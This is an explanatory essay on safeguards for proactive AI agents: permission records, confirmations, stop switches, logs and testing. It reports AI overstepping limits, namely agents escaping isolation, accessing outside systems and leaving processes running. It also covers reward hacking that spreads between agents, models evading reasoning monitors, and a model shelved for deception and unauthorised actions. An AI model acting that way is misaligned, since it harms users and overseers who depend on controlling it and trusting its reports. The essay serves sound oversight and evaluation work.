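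The consultant's client can't change the agent's settings. Horvitz's rule counts value "for the user", and Tang and colleagues' formula also mainly counts benefits to the user and the task. A designer can include other people in the calculation. If the client loses 20 points from an unnecessary cancellation and the consultant loses 10, the threshold for acting rises from 0.80 to 0.93. But somebody has to think of the client, estimate his loss and decide whether to weigh it equally with hers. The agent is also unlikely to correct the omission by itself, because the consultant can show it a mistake by rejecting a draft or undoing a change, while the client may just take his business elsewhere.

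### Removing actions before the sum

Tang and colleagues address part of this by ruling out some actions before the agent compares any values. An action must be on a list of what the agent has permission to do, and its chance of causing a severe loss can't exceed a tolerance, ε (epsilon). If cancelling client meetings isn't on the consultant's list, the assistant may not cancel one even when p is 0.99, however valuable the client. It writes a draft instead, or asks for permission. This is much closer to how a right works, because no benefit can make a ruled-out action permissible.

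Someone still has to choose ε and decide what counts as severe, so setting the risk limit requires some of the same weighing. A limit on each action can also allow a high total risk when the agent acts often. If the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of severe harm per action, and the assistant takes ten actions a day for each of the firm's 200 staff, those 2,000 daily actions could cause up to one severe harm every five working days on average. And because the agent estimates the risk itself, an overconfident agent can approve actions that exceed the limit.

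The user's permission is not always enough, because the consultant can't give away rights that belong to someone else. She could tick a box that lets the assistant use any password it finds, which would add the action to the permitted list, but the client would not have agreed to it. The designer therefore has to prohibit some actions regardless of what the user permits. Tang and colleagues describe their formula as "not a legal or ethical necessity test", and it can't identify which actions to prohibit.

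A list of forbidden actions also doesn't cover the harm of saying nothing. Compulsory alerts, such as the firm's warning about ibuprofen and warfarin, have to stay outside the comparison between speaking and staying silent, so that the assistant gives them even when silence would score higher. Somebody has to identify these cases in advance, and whenever they miss one, the assistant will weigh a person's safety against the inconvenience of an interruption.

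## Setting permissions, confirmations, stops and records

An agent can rule out forbidden actions only if somebody has written down which actions it may take. The consultant's firm has to do this before her assistant starts work. It also has to decide which actions need her confirmation, who can stop the assistant, and what the assistant must record.

### The permission record

Tang and colleagues propose a ledger of permissions that lists the objects an agent may deal with, the purposes it may serve, the actions it may take and when each permission expires. The consultant's ledger might let the assistant move internal meetings in her own diary, to remove clashes, until 31 March.

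The record is safest in the program that runs the agent, where the model can't edit it. When the model calls a tool, the program checks for an unexpired entry that covers the object, the purpose and the action. If there isn't one, the program refuses the call, and the model can still offer a draft or ask for permission. Purpose is the hardest field to enforce. The program can detect that the model is opening a bank statement but not why, so somebody has to compare the purposes the model gives with what it does next.

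Under Tang and colleagues' rules, the record changes only when the system has verified that someone gave consent, changed its scope or withdrew it. The consultant could do this on a settings page behind her own login. A sentence in an email wouldn't count, however urgent it sounded. This check is meant to prevent mistakes like Ash's false emergency alert, which began with a message from a researcher posing as Ash's owner.

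Past acceptance of help doesn't change the record either. If the consultant has accepted twelve drafts in a row for moving internal meetings, the assistant can reasonably think she is more likely to accept the thirteenth. But she read each draft before accepting it, which may be why she was comfortable, and she would lose that chance if the assistant started moving meetings by itself. The assistant can also learn little from her answers about client meetings. She may also have accepted some drafts because "accept" was the largest button on the screen. Tang and colleagues warn that persuasive defaults can produce a high acceptance rate.

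A good human assistant would probably stop asking permission after the twelfth draft, and most employers would be glad. The software can get the same result by first asking its user whether, until the end of March, it may move internal meetings without checking with her. If she agrees, the software records her permission in an entry she can find and delete, which she couldn't do if it had merely inferred her permission.

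### Two sample records

The table shows a record for an agent that advises a clinic's patient. The clinic sets the outer limits, and the patient grants permissions within them.

| Object | Purpose | What the agent may do | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her list of medicines and allergies | Catch dangerous combinations | Read it and warn her | One year |
| What she writes about her symptoms | Help her decide where to seek care | Give general information and suggest whom to consult | End of the conversation |
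| The clinic's appointment book | Arrange a visit she has asked for | Propose times, and book once she confirms | When the visit is booked |
| Her doctor's inbox | Report a suspected reaction to a medicine | Send a message that she has read and approved | Three months |
| Her shopping, location and family's records | None | Nothing | Not applicable |

The agent is not allowed to diagnose her or change a dose. She also can't give it access to her husband's prescriptions, because only he can do that. If she withdraws access to her list of medicines, the agent can no longer warn her about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, and it should tell her so at the time.

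The record for the major's staff-planning assistant has more short permissions, because the situation changes faster.

| Object | Purpose | What the agent may do | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming reports and the target list | Find conflicts between them | Read both and warn the duty officer | End of the deployment |
| The operations map | Keep it current | Edit it, keeping every earlier version | End of the shift |
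| Draft orders | Prepare plans for the major | Write and revise drafts | When the operation ends |
| Messages to the military police | Clear the bridge road for one convoy | Send after the major confirms the place and time | 06:30 that morning |
| The legal adviser's inbox | Report a possible misuse of a protected site or emblem | Send, with a copy to the major | End of the deployment |
| Drone crews and artillery | None | Nothing | Not applicable |

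With this record, the assistant could still mistake a school for an enemy storehouse, but the program would not send the coordinates to a drone crew. The assistant could still warn the duty officer at three in the morning.

Users cannot authorize an agent to do everything. Gabriel and colleagues suggest, as a starting point, that an agent should not be allowed to do anything that would be illegal for its user to do, though they concede that the law sometimes doesn't cover a case or is ambiguous.

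Detailed records take work to maintain. If each of the firm's 200 staff had 30 permissions that lapsed every month, they would have to make 6,000 renewals, which would take more than 33 hours at 20 seconds each. People would soon renew without reading. Instead, the firm could let permission to read a diary run for a year and make permission to spend money lapse after each trip.

### When to ask for confirmation

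Suppose the assistant asks the consultant for approval 200 times a day. If she spends 30 seconds on each request, they take 100 minutes, which may be more time than the assistant saves her. If she spends three seconds on each, they take ten minutes. But three seconds is enough to read a subject line, not to notice that the assistant doesn't know about her husband's offer to go to the school.

If two of the 200 requests are mistakes, she learns from the other 198 that pressing "yes" is safe. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) points out that people are more likely to misplace their trust in a system that is right most of the time. Hurried approval can also make her look responsible for a mistake she had no real chance to catch.

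If the assistant asks about only ten of the 200 actions, she can spend two minutes on each and finish in 20 minutes. The designer can choose these actions based on how fully people could undo each one and whom it affects.

| | Affects only the user | Affects other people |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Relabel a diary entry: act and log it | Move next month's team meeting: act and tell everyone invited |
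| Costly to undo | Book a train with a £15 cancellation fee: act within a spending limit | Cancel a client review: ask every time |
| Impossible to undo | Delete the only copy of her notes: ask every time and show what would go | Send a confidential brief outside the firm: ask her and a second person |

Tang and colleagues grade permissions similarly, separating reading, drafting, reversible changes, messages to outsiders and irreversible commitments. They caution that a reversible action can still cause harm. An action can also become harder to undo over time. If the agent cancels Thursday's review on Monday, it can restore the meeting an hour later with an apology. If it cancels at half past two on Thursday, the client is already in a taxi on the way there. The program therefore has to grade each action when the agent proposes it, because a fixed grade for the calendar tool can't account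 for this change.

In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel and colleagues propose check-ins for high-stakes decisions, logs of what agents do, and a way for people to seek redress. They don't specify what a check-in should contain.

In a useful check-in, the agent would name the exact action, the people it affects and anything it has guessed. For Thursday's clash, the most useful detail would be the assistant's assumption that nobody else can go to the school, because the consultant can correct that immediately. For the bridge road, the assistant should mark "morning" as its own guess.

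The designer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. If the consultant doesn't reply, the draft should stay where it is. For the major, waiting can do harm too, because a convoy may run into traffic if she is asleep when the request to close the road arrives. She can decide beforehand whether that request goes to her deputy or lapses, but the assistant shouldn't treat her silence as a yes.

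Software can help choose which requests reach a person. OpenAI generally requires staff who use Codex, its coding tool, to run a checker called Auto-Review, which sends risky-looking operations back to the user, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Suppose a similar checker flagged 20 of the consultant's 200 actions, including nine in ten of the harmful ones. If two actions a day were harmful, one would get through unflagged every five days on average. If she caught every harmful action that was flagged, this would still be better than hurriedly approving all 200, as long as hurrying would have made her miss more than one in ten of the harmful ones.

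### Who can stop the agent, and how fast

Confirmation only protects against actions that somebody thought to list, so people also need a way to halt the agent. More people should be able to stop it than to restart it. On many firing ranges, anyone who sees a danger can call a halt, but only the person in charge can resume. The consultant and her colleagues could all pause the assistant, but only its named manager could restart it, after reading the log. Some unnecessary stops are inevitable under this rule, and one in the middle of a payroll run could be expensive.

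OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system that the company uses to track research jobs and halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), explains the steps. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can raise an alert or pause the job itself, depending on the risk. To stop a job, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which then refuses the job's next request for model output because the job no longer has permission to run. The delay occurs because the system briefly stores earlier authorisations, and OpenAI is working to shorten it.

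This switch is part of the system that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. The consultant's firm could do the same by putting its switch in the program that runs the assistant. Instructing the model to stop when told would be a much weaker safeguard. The switch also has to stop anything the agent has started. Ash left two background programs running after announcing that its task was complete, and halting the model wouldn't have ended them.

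A fast stop switch helps only once somebody decides to use it. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's research agents sent questions to an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no such access. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Its systems now stop a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. An automatic stop suits a sign this clear, but would be much harder to define for bad advice.

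Thirty-five seconds can also be too long. An agent that takes one action a second could take 35 more in that time, and a single action is enough to send a message with the wrong coordinates. The firm could hold every outgoing email for a minute, so that a stop within 35 seconds would still keep it from being sent. For actions that can't wait that long, a stop offers little protection, and the designer has to rely on permissions and confirmation.

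Designers must also decide what happens if the stopping system breaks. OpenAI's stopping system then refuses all requests until it is working again, which engineers call failing closed. The consultant would lose her assistant for a few hours, but the major might not be warned that children are back at a school on the target list. The major's assistant could instead lose its power to send instructions but keep a separate channel for warnings, and it should tell the duty officer that it is no longer fully working.

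Control Room covers research jobs, not the agents that customers use. OpenAI has separate procedures for withdrawing its public services, but these wouldn't help the consultant's firm if the problem were only with the firm's own assistant, so the firm needs its own off switch and someone on duty who can use it.

### What a stopped agent leaves behind

An immediate stop can leave things worse than finishing the task or never starting it would. If the assistant is moving the workshop and stops after cancelling the old room but before booking the new one, twelve people will have nowhere to meet. In the brigade, if the assistant stops after the military police have closed the road but before telling them when to reopen it, the closure could delay an ambulance.

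The agent should therefore have both an emergency stop, which cuts it off at once, and an orderly stop, which lets it finish or reverse its current step but not begin another. If the major suspects that an enemy has fed the assistant false reports, she needs the emergency stop, because she can't trust the assistant to finish or reverse the step properly. If she only wants to change the plan, the orderly stop is safer.

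Tang and colleagues list features that make recovery easier, including previews, records for undoing changes, and a way for a person to take over. They also recommend "idempotent" actions, which have the same effect however often the agent repeats them. For example, a payment can carry a unique number so that the bank ignores the duplicate if the agent restarts and sends it again.

A person who takes over from the agent needs to know what it has finished, what it has left half done and what it has promised. The promises are easiest to miss because they may exist only in messages. If the agent has told a speaker that the firm will pay her train fare, somebody has to honour that promise or withdraw it. The program should record all three as the agent works, since an emergency stop leaves the agent no time to write them down.

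### What to log

After an unrequested act, people will ask why the agent acted at all, so a log of its messages isn't enough. Tang and colleagues want a faithful record of the evidence that triggered an act, the important uncertainties and the permission checks, instead of an explanation that the agent generates afterwards. Replit's agent offered that sort of explanation when it said it had panicked. For the cancelled client review, the log should contain:

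- what started the loop, which was the school's email on Monday morning
- the text the model received, including saved notes, and the versions of the model and its instructions
- the options it compared, including waiting, and its estimate that the consultant needed help
- the permission the program relied on, and who had granted it
- the action and its result, and whether anyone saw, confirmed or reversed it

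The manager could see from these entries that the assistant had no information about the husband's phone call on Sunday. She could also see whether the consultant had allowed the assistant to cancel client meetings or the firm had switched this on by default. That would help her decide which setting to change.

The log should include any reasoning the model wrote before acting. OpenAI regards a model that writes down an intention to cheat as easier to monitor than one that doesn't. But investigators should treat such reasoning only as a clue and check it against the other entries.

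Checks that end with the agent saying nothing also need to be logged, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it overlooked a danger or noticed it and stayed quiet. If the firm's 200 assistants each wake once an hour, they make 4,800 checks a day, and most will end in silence. One line may be enough for each silent check, with full records kept for actions, questions, suggestions, and cases where the agent found a possible danger but said nothing.

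Mitchell and colleagues warn that recording and comparing an agent's interactions, even for a good purpose such as consistency, creates risks of surveillance and privacy breaches. The clinic's log would contain symptoms, and the firm's would contain clients' emails, including some from people who never agreed to deal with an agent. The firm could keep the full text for 90 days and after that only the times, actions and permissions, unless someone has complained. This would protect more people's privacy, but a client who discovered a harm in the fourth month would have less evidence.

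### What to tell people

Before the consultant switches the assistant on, she should know that it may speak or act without being asked, what it reads, whether its maker earns money from its suggestions, and whom to contact about a problem. When it speaks or acts unprompted, it should briefly give its reason, such as "the school moved your appointment", and show her how to undo the action or stop similar ones. A weekly summary is enough for relabelled diary entries, but she needs to hear immediately about anything that affects other people, while she can still fix it.

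Telling her about an unauthorised cancellation a second later doesn't make it permissible, although the notice may save the client a wasted journey.

People outside the firm need less detail, but they can't look at the assistant's settings, so a message to the client should state that software sent it on the consultant's behalf and give a way to reach a person. The client could then ring the consultant before taking his business elsewhere.

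Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says OpenAI supports a legal duty for AI companies to promptly notify affected parties in writing when their models cause certain security breaches. The duty would apply when a model, during development or testing, gets past another organisation's security controls without authorisation and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information. This would cover the break-in at Hugging Face but not the attack on Scott Shambaugh, because the agent that wrote about him was already in use and got past no security controls.

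OpenAI also has an internal disclosure policy. 日本時事新聞 reports that any employee can propose publishing an incident, and that the company's safety advisory group settles disagreements. OpenAI says it investigates failed safeguards whether or not they caused harm, which should uncover some near misses. But the company still chooses what to publish, so a legal duty that covered more than security breaches would protect outsiders better.

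### Whether to build fully autonomous agents at all

Mitchell and colleagues wrote their paper at Hugging Face, well over a year before OpenAI's agent broke into the company's systems. They argue that people should not build fully autonomous agents, whatever safeguards surround them. They distinguish five levels of agent by how much the model controls:

1. The program only displays the model's output.
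2. The model chooses between paths that a programmer has written.
3. The model chooses a tool and the details to give it.
4. The model decides which step to take next and whether to carry on.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

They call an agent at the fifth level fully autonomous. They consider values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and argue that many risks increase as people give up control. Errors build on one another, steps that seem safe separately can combine to cause harm, and an agent that creates its own code can cause security breaches its developers didn't foresee. They acknowledge that some benefits, such as efficiency, can also increase, but they find no clear benefit in giving up control completely and prefer semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control. Their evidence comes from product descriptions, industry surveys and earlier research, so it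 is more useful for identifying risks than for measuring them.

Their levels don't closely match how much harm an agent can do. The consultant's assistant is only at the fourth level, because people chose its tools, but it can still lose the firm a client. An agent that writes a short program to add up a spreadsheet on an isolated computer is at the fifth level but can do little damage. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues partly avoid this problem by defining full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". The spreadsheet agent would then be acceptable, and their position would be much closer to graded permission.

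Graded permission specifies what an agent can affect, for how long and with whose consent. Tang and colleagues propose that an agent step down from acting to assisting or asking when the risk is high or its confidence is low. If the consultant has to confirm ten of 200 daily actions, the assistant can do the other 190 without her. She keeps most of the benefit and can give her full attention to the few actions that could hurt somebody badly. Wide autonomy inside a closed environment can also be useful. OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and nobody could have approved every step.

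This reply is weak because it assumes the limits will hold. OpenAI's agent reached Hugging Face from an environment meant to be isolated, and according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the lesson was that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI's answer, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), is to combine isolation with alignment training, filters and monitoring, so that one layer can catch what another misses. That is sensible, but an agent that can get past its limits may belong at the fifth level even if its permission record puts it at the fourth. Permissions can also grow gradually. Each new one may look harmless, but after a year the assistant may have powers that nobody would have granted all at once.

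Graded permission is the better policy for diaries and drafts, because people can notice and repair most mistakes. The case for refusing autonomy is strongest where a single mistake could kill. Mitchell and colleagues recall that in 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. A person who could see only the faulty system would have had little reason to doubt it. Requiring the major to confirm a strike likewise protects little if she can check only her assistant's summary.

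## Testing the agent and judging the result

An agent can overreach and still get the right result, so a test that checks only the result can pass an agent that did what its user had forbidden. Suppose the consultant has told her assistant to show her every change first, but it moves a team meeting that overlaps with her dental appointment without showing her. If everyone is free at the new time, a tester who compared the new diary with the best possible diary would give the assistant full marks.

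The result also doesn't show whether the help came at a good moment. Kaur and colleagues point out in their workshop report that help can be correct but mistimed, or useful but intrusive. A tester therefore needs to know what the agent produced, what the user had allowed, and what the user was doing at the time.

### Proactivity-Gym

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) describes Proactivity-Gym, a test that scores these things separately. It has ten scenarios, on subjects such as travel, finance and health, each covering seven to ten simulated days. Messages arrive, deadlines pass, and the agent's earlier actions affect what can happen later.

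In the shopping scenario, a user called Jordan asks whether a monitor really costs £150. A good agent works out that the monitor fits Jordan's desk but needs a £10 cable. Jordan can be one of three user types, which determines what the agent may do next. The Reviewer wants to give approval before the agent even saves a shopping plan. The Planner lets the agent save the plan but not buy anything, while the Operator has also allowed the £160 purchase. Buying the monitor without asking is therefore right for the Operator but overreach for the other two.

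A language model writes the simulated user's replies, but fixed rules determine whether the user approves a request. An agent therefore can't get permission by wording its request persuasively, as it might with a real person.

Oh and colleagues tested nine models, each in up to three harnesses (the programs that run a model's loop), making 23 combinations. They ran each combination through every scenario three times with each type of user, for 2,070 runs in total. The table gives each model's average across its harnesses.

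| Score | What earns it | Claude Opus 5 | Other eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful work | Spotting needs and meeting them correctly | 65.1 out of 100 | 21 to 55 |
| Timing | Putting the urgent one of two competing tasks first and explicitly postponing the other | 51.7% | Below 20% |
| Degree of intervention | Preparing, suggesting or acting as this user prefers for this task | 52.4% | 39% to 51% |

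The 52.4% score counts doing too little as a failure, as well as overreach, so it doesn't mean that Opus 5 overreached almost half the time. On tasks that the user had delegated completely, the models finished without a valid attempt to act in 77% of cases, and Opus 5 did so in 46%. An assessor needs separate figures for overreach and for doing too little. Otherwise a developer could raise the combined score by making the agent act more readily, even if it then overreached more often.

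The harness also matters. When Oh and colleagues moved Opus 5 from Claude Code to OpenClaw, its score for useful work rose from 62.7 to 67.4 and its timing from 41% to 62%, but its match with the user's preferred degree of intervention fell from 54% to 50%. A firm should therefore test the model in the harness it plans to use. More reasoning didn't improve this match much either. Between having reasoning switched off and using its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's match rose only from 51% to 54%, while its score for useful work rose from 50 to 59.

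### AI judges and human judges

Two other AI models read the records and rated how much a user would trust each agent. Their ratings correlated more strongly with useful work (0.70, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one) than with respecting the user's preferred degree of intervention (0.23). Opus 5 received 4.60 out of 5 for technical competence and 4.72 for being understandable, although it misjudged how much to intervene on nearly half its tasks.

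Competence is a good reason for trust, so the 0.70 isn't a mistake in itself, but the judges gave too little weight to whether the agent had kept to the user's wishes. A second AI judge would not have exposed this, because the two agreed closely (0.89). They also gave the same verdict on timing in 90% of runs, but correct timing was so rare that two judges guessing independently at the same rates would have agreed about 82% of the time.

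Oh and colleagues asked 30 students and professionals to read 14 scenarios and imagine being the user. In 88.3% of comparisons between two agents that did equally good work, participants chose the one that respected the user's limits.

Participants were less strict about an agent that did too little. Some comparisons paired an agent that completed the work but ignored the user's preference with one that respected the preference but left the work incomplete. Participants chose the agent that respected the preference 68.3% of the time when the user had required approval, but only 15% of the time when the user had delegated the task. In the delegated case, they mostly preferred the other agent, which asked unnecessarily but did the work well.

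Participants also followed four agents through a simulated week and rated their trust from 1 to 5 on days 2, 4 and 7. In one case, the user had asked to approve every review session for a language class. On day 4, the agent added a session without asking, though it was in a free slot and caused no harm. Across the histories that mixed good and bad behavior, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent first went against the user's wishes and rose by 1.27 when it followed them again. In histories where the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants thought the last act was appropriate.

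An agent can also lose trust by asking too often. One participant wrote about an agent that had full permission to act, "I stopped trusting it after it asked the user again twice".

Timing mattered about as much as permission. Participants would have accepted correct help only 26.7% of the time if it competed with the user's current work, but 97.8% of the time if the agent worked overnight, even when they would have to correct the result in the morning. A tester who scored only the quality of the work would have ranked the correct but badly timed help higher, contrary to participants' preferences.

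Nobody in the study had an agent acting on their own diary or money. All the participants knew language models well, and 30 people are too few to establish how much a slip reduces trust. The survey page also reminded them of their earlier rating, which may have encouraged them to record a change. It is reasonable to conclude that harmless overreach can damage trust, but not that a consultant or an officer would lose 1.86 points of trust.

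### What a tester should measure

Suppose the consultant's assistant checks her diary and email once an hour, and she needs help at 20 of 1,000 checks. An assistant that never spoke would be right 98% of the time. A second assistant speaks 30 times, 15 of them when she needs help. It raises 15 false alarms and misses five times when she needs help, so it is wrong 20 times and is also right 98% of the time. Accuracy therefore can't be used to tell the two apart, even though the second met three-quarters of her needs and the first met none.

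Tang and colleagues recommend measuring each kind of error separately. The table adapts their list and adds one way each measure can mislead.

| Measure | What to count | How a poor agent could still look good |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Unneeded interventions per hour | It almost never speaks |
| Missed needs | Share of real needs it didn't meet | It speaks constantly |
| Timing | Share of interventions that come while they can still help, and how early or late they are | The tester accepts any warning before the event |
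| Calibration | How closely its estimates match what happens | It gives every case the same average estimate |
| Overreach | Attempts to exceed its permissions, and how severe they were | The program blocks the attempts and nobody counts them |
| Burden on the user | Interruptions, questions and the time she needs to get back to work | She accepts suggestions to make them stop |

To measure timing, the tester needs a rule for matching warnings to events. The tester decides when a warning about Thursday's clash would be useful, say from Monday morning to Wednesday evening. One warning in that period counts as a success. If the assistant sends three, the other two count as false alarms. A warning at half past two on Thursday is too late, so it counts as both a false alarm and a missed need.

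To measure overreach, the tester should count what the agent tried to do. Oh and colleagues scored the degree of intervention an agent attempted even if its tool call failed, because the failure was due to luck rather than restraint. If the permission record stops the assistant from reading a client's calendar, nobody is harmed, but the attempt is still a near miss, and the next version of the program might not block it.

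Tang and colleagues also recommend testing the content of an intervention twice, once at moments the tester chooses and once at moments the agent chooses. If the agent writes good drafts in the first test but annoys people in the second, the problem is how it decides when to speak.

Good scores on all these measures don't show that intervening does more good than staying silent. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks would fail without help. An agent that predicts failure fairly well steps in often, rescues ten of those 20 and disrupts 15 that were going well, so 25 tasks now fail. Tang and colleagues suggest that, where it is safe and ethical, researchers decide at random at each real opportunity whether the agent may intervene, then compare the outcomes. This would suit suggestions about moving meetings, but nobody should withhold the warning about ibuprofen and warfarin for the sake of an experiment.

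### What a clean record proves

Suppose a developer runs 300 trials and the assistant never exceeds its permissions. If its true chance of a violation on each trial is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that remains plausible with 95% confidence, the tester sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. After 300 trials without a violation, the violation rate could still be about 1%.

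| Clean independent trials | Highest plausible violation rate | Violations to expect at that rate in 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

If the firm's 200 assistants each take ten actions a day, together they take 10,000 in a working week. The true violation rate may be far below 1%, but the 300 trials can't rule out 100 violations in that week.

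The same calculation applies to a developer's results. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in its products, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. That is a large improvement, but how much a buyer can conclude from the 0% depends on the number of trials. If there were no violations in 50 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, compared with 0.1% if there were none in 3,000.

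Repeated trials are often not independent. If the developer runs ten scenarios 30 times each, and the agent always behaves the same way in each scenario, the 300 trials contain only ten independent results. The true rate across similar scenarios could then be as high as 26%. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the work people will give the agent, so 300 trials with tidy diaries are little evidence of how it will behave in a week when the school, the client and the dentist all reschedule.

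The tester must also be able to recognise a violation. If the checks catch only 80% of violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as 1.25% after 300 clean trials. Monitoring the model's written reasoning won't always reveal the violations that the checks miss. In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found that such models could evade this monitoring under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers had told them to try. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

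### When agents learn from one another

The firm's 200 assistants may share notes about which actions worked. If they do, an assistant that behaves well when tested alone may still misbehave in the group, because it can copy another assistant's misconduct.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming tasks that nobody could complete honestly. One check required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the checks and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Across 17 experiments, Vaid recorded the work of 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it worked.

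Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared file listing each other's code and whether the automatic checks had accepted it. When that file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work, though the models and the rule were the same. A developer who tested only single agents would have badly underestimated how often agents could cheat in a team.

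Cheats could spread even when they were rejected. An AI reviewer of the code approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. They could still learn a working method from the record, even though it was marked "rejected".

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours, and made one agent cheat in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. In smaller teams, warnings worked much better before the checks had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't label the cheat, compared with 82% if the cheat was labelled as accepted.

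These rates won't carry over directly to office work. Every task was a programming problem with a deliberate fault, most experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. On the second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty check in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. By the 3/n rule, 84 cases without a failure to report are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3.6%. But most of Vaid's conditions ran six agents on each of 14 problems, and if a model always treats a given problem the same way, the upper limit is closer to 19%.

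Still, the experiments suggest a test for the firm. A tester can add an unauthorized action to the shared notes, such as moving a client meeting without asking, mark it "completed", and count how many assistants do the same. If they copy it, the firm should have the program mark an action as successful only after checking that it was permitted. Vaid similarly recommends running hidden tests on code before accepting it. The firm could also remove the bad example from the notes, though Vaid did not test whether that works.

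### What military testing must add

An army testing the major's assistant needs all these measures, but it also faces an enemy who looks for weaknesses. The 3/n rule treats violations as chance events. A false report in a particular format might make the assistant warn of children at an empty building. Even 3,000 ordinary trials may never include that format, but an enemy who discovers it can use it every night. The army therefore needs a team that tries to deceive the assistant, with time to learn from failed attempts and freedom to use unfair tactics.

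The trials should also include the conditions that make staff work difficult, such as lost communications, late reports and officers who haven't slept. Models in crisis simulations gave different advice depending on the deadline or language setting, so testers should present the same decision repeatedly while varying such details. They should also check what the assistant does when its connection fails halfway through sending an order.

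Testing the assistant alone would miss much of the danger, because the major may approve whatever it suggests. Testers could leave the reopened school out of the assistant's summary but keep the report about it in the files, then count how many officers notice the school before approving a strike. They could compare that count with one from officers who have only the files. If 12 of 20 officers notice the school with the assistant and 17 of 20 notice it without, the assistant may have made approval less careful, although groups this small can't settle the question. Testers should also record how long each group takes, since a slower decision can lead to deaths too.

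Some harms are so serious that no practical number of trials would be reassuring. To show that the assistant sends a fatal message without orders less than once in a million decisions, the army would need about three million independent trials in which it never does so. The army could run that many in simulation, but nobody could be sure that the simulated battles resembled the next real one. This is a strong reason to keep the assistant disconnected from drone crews, however well it scores in testing.

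States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. It would be safer to review even an assistant that only drafts orders, although an army may argue that it is none of these. It would also be safer to repeat the review when a new model or connection changes what the assistant can do.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

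Tests of this kind stopped a major OpenAI release in 2026. The company had planned to bring GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". She said it also fell slightly short in how it told users about the work it had done.

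*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw high levels of deception in the model, and that it would go beyond a request without checking back for further directions. Yet *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that people had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. A company that judged the model only on its finished work might have released it.

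The two faults make each other worse. If an agent exceeds its instructions but honestly reports doing so, the user can object and perhaps undo the damage. If it also misreports what it did, the user may not know there is anything to undo, and tests that rely on the agent's account will miss violations.

The predecessor was GPT-6 Astra, which stayed within its target in every case of OpenAI's test. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model only weeks earlier. An assessor therefore can't assume that a good result carries over to the next version, even when the name barely changes.

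The decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a planned release because of overreach. It is weaker evidence that the testing process is sound, because OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and judged its own model. An outside assessor would want to know the standard before the results came in.

### Questions for an assessor

- Did the testers use the same model, harness, instructions and permissions that people will use?
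- How often did the agent try to exceed its permissions, including attempts that the program blocked?
- How often did it do less than the user wanted, or miss a need altogether?
- How many independent trials support each clean result, and what violation rate do they leave possible?
- Did people check the AI judges' ratings, especially for competent work that nobody had authorised?
- Does the agent's account of its work match the log?
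- What do the other agents do after one of them breaks a rule and succeeds?
- Are users, and the people around them, better off than if the agent had stayed silent?
- Which results would stop the release, and who committed to that before the tests began?
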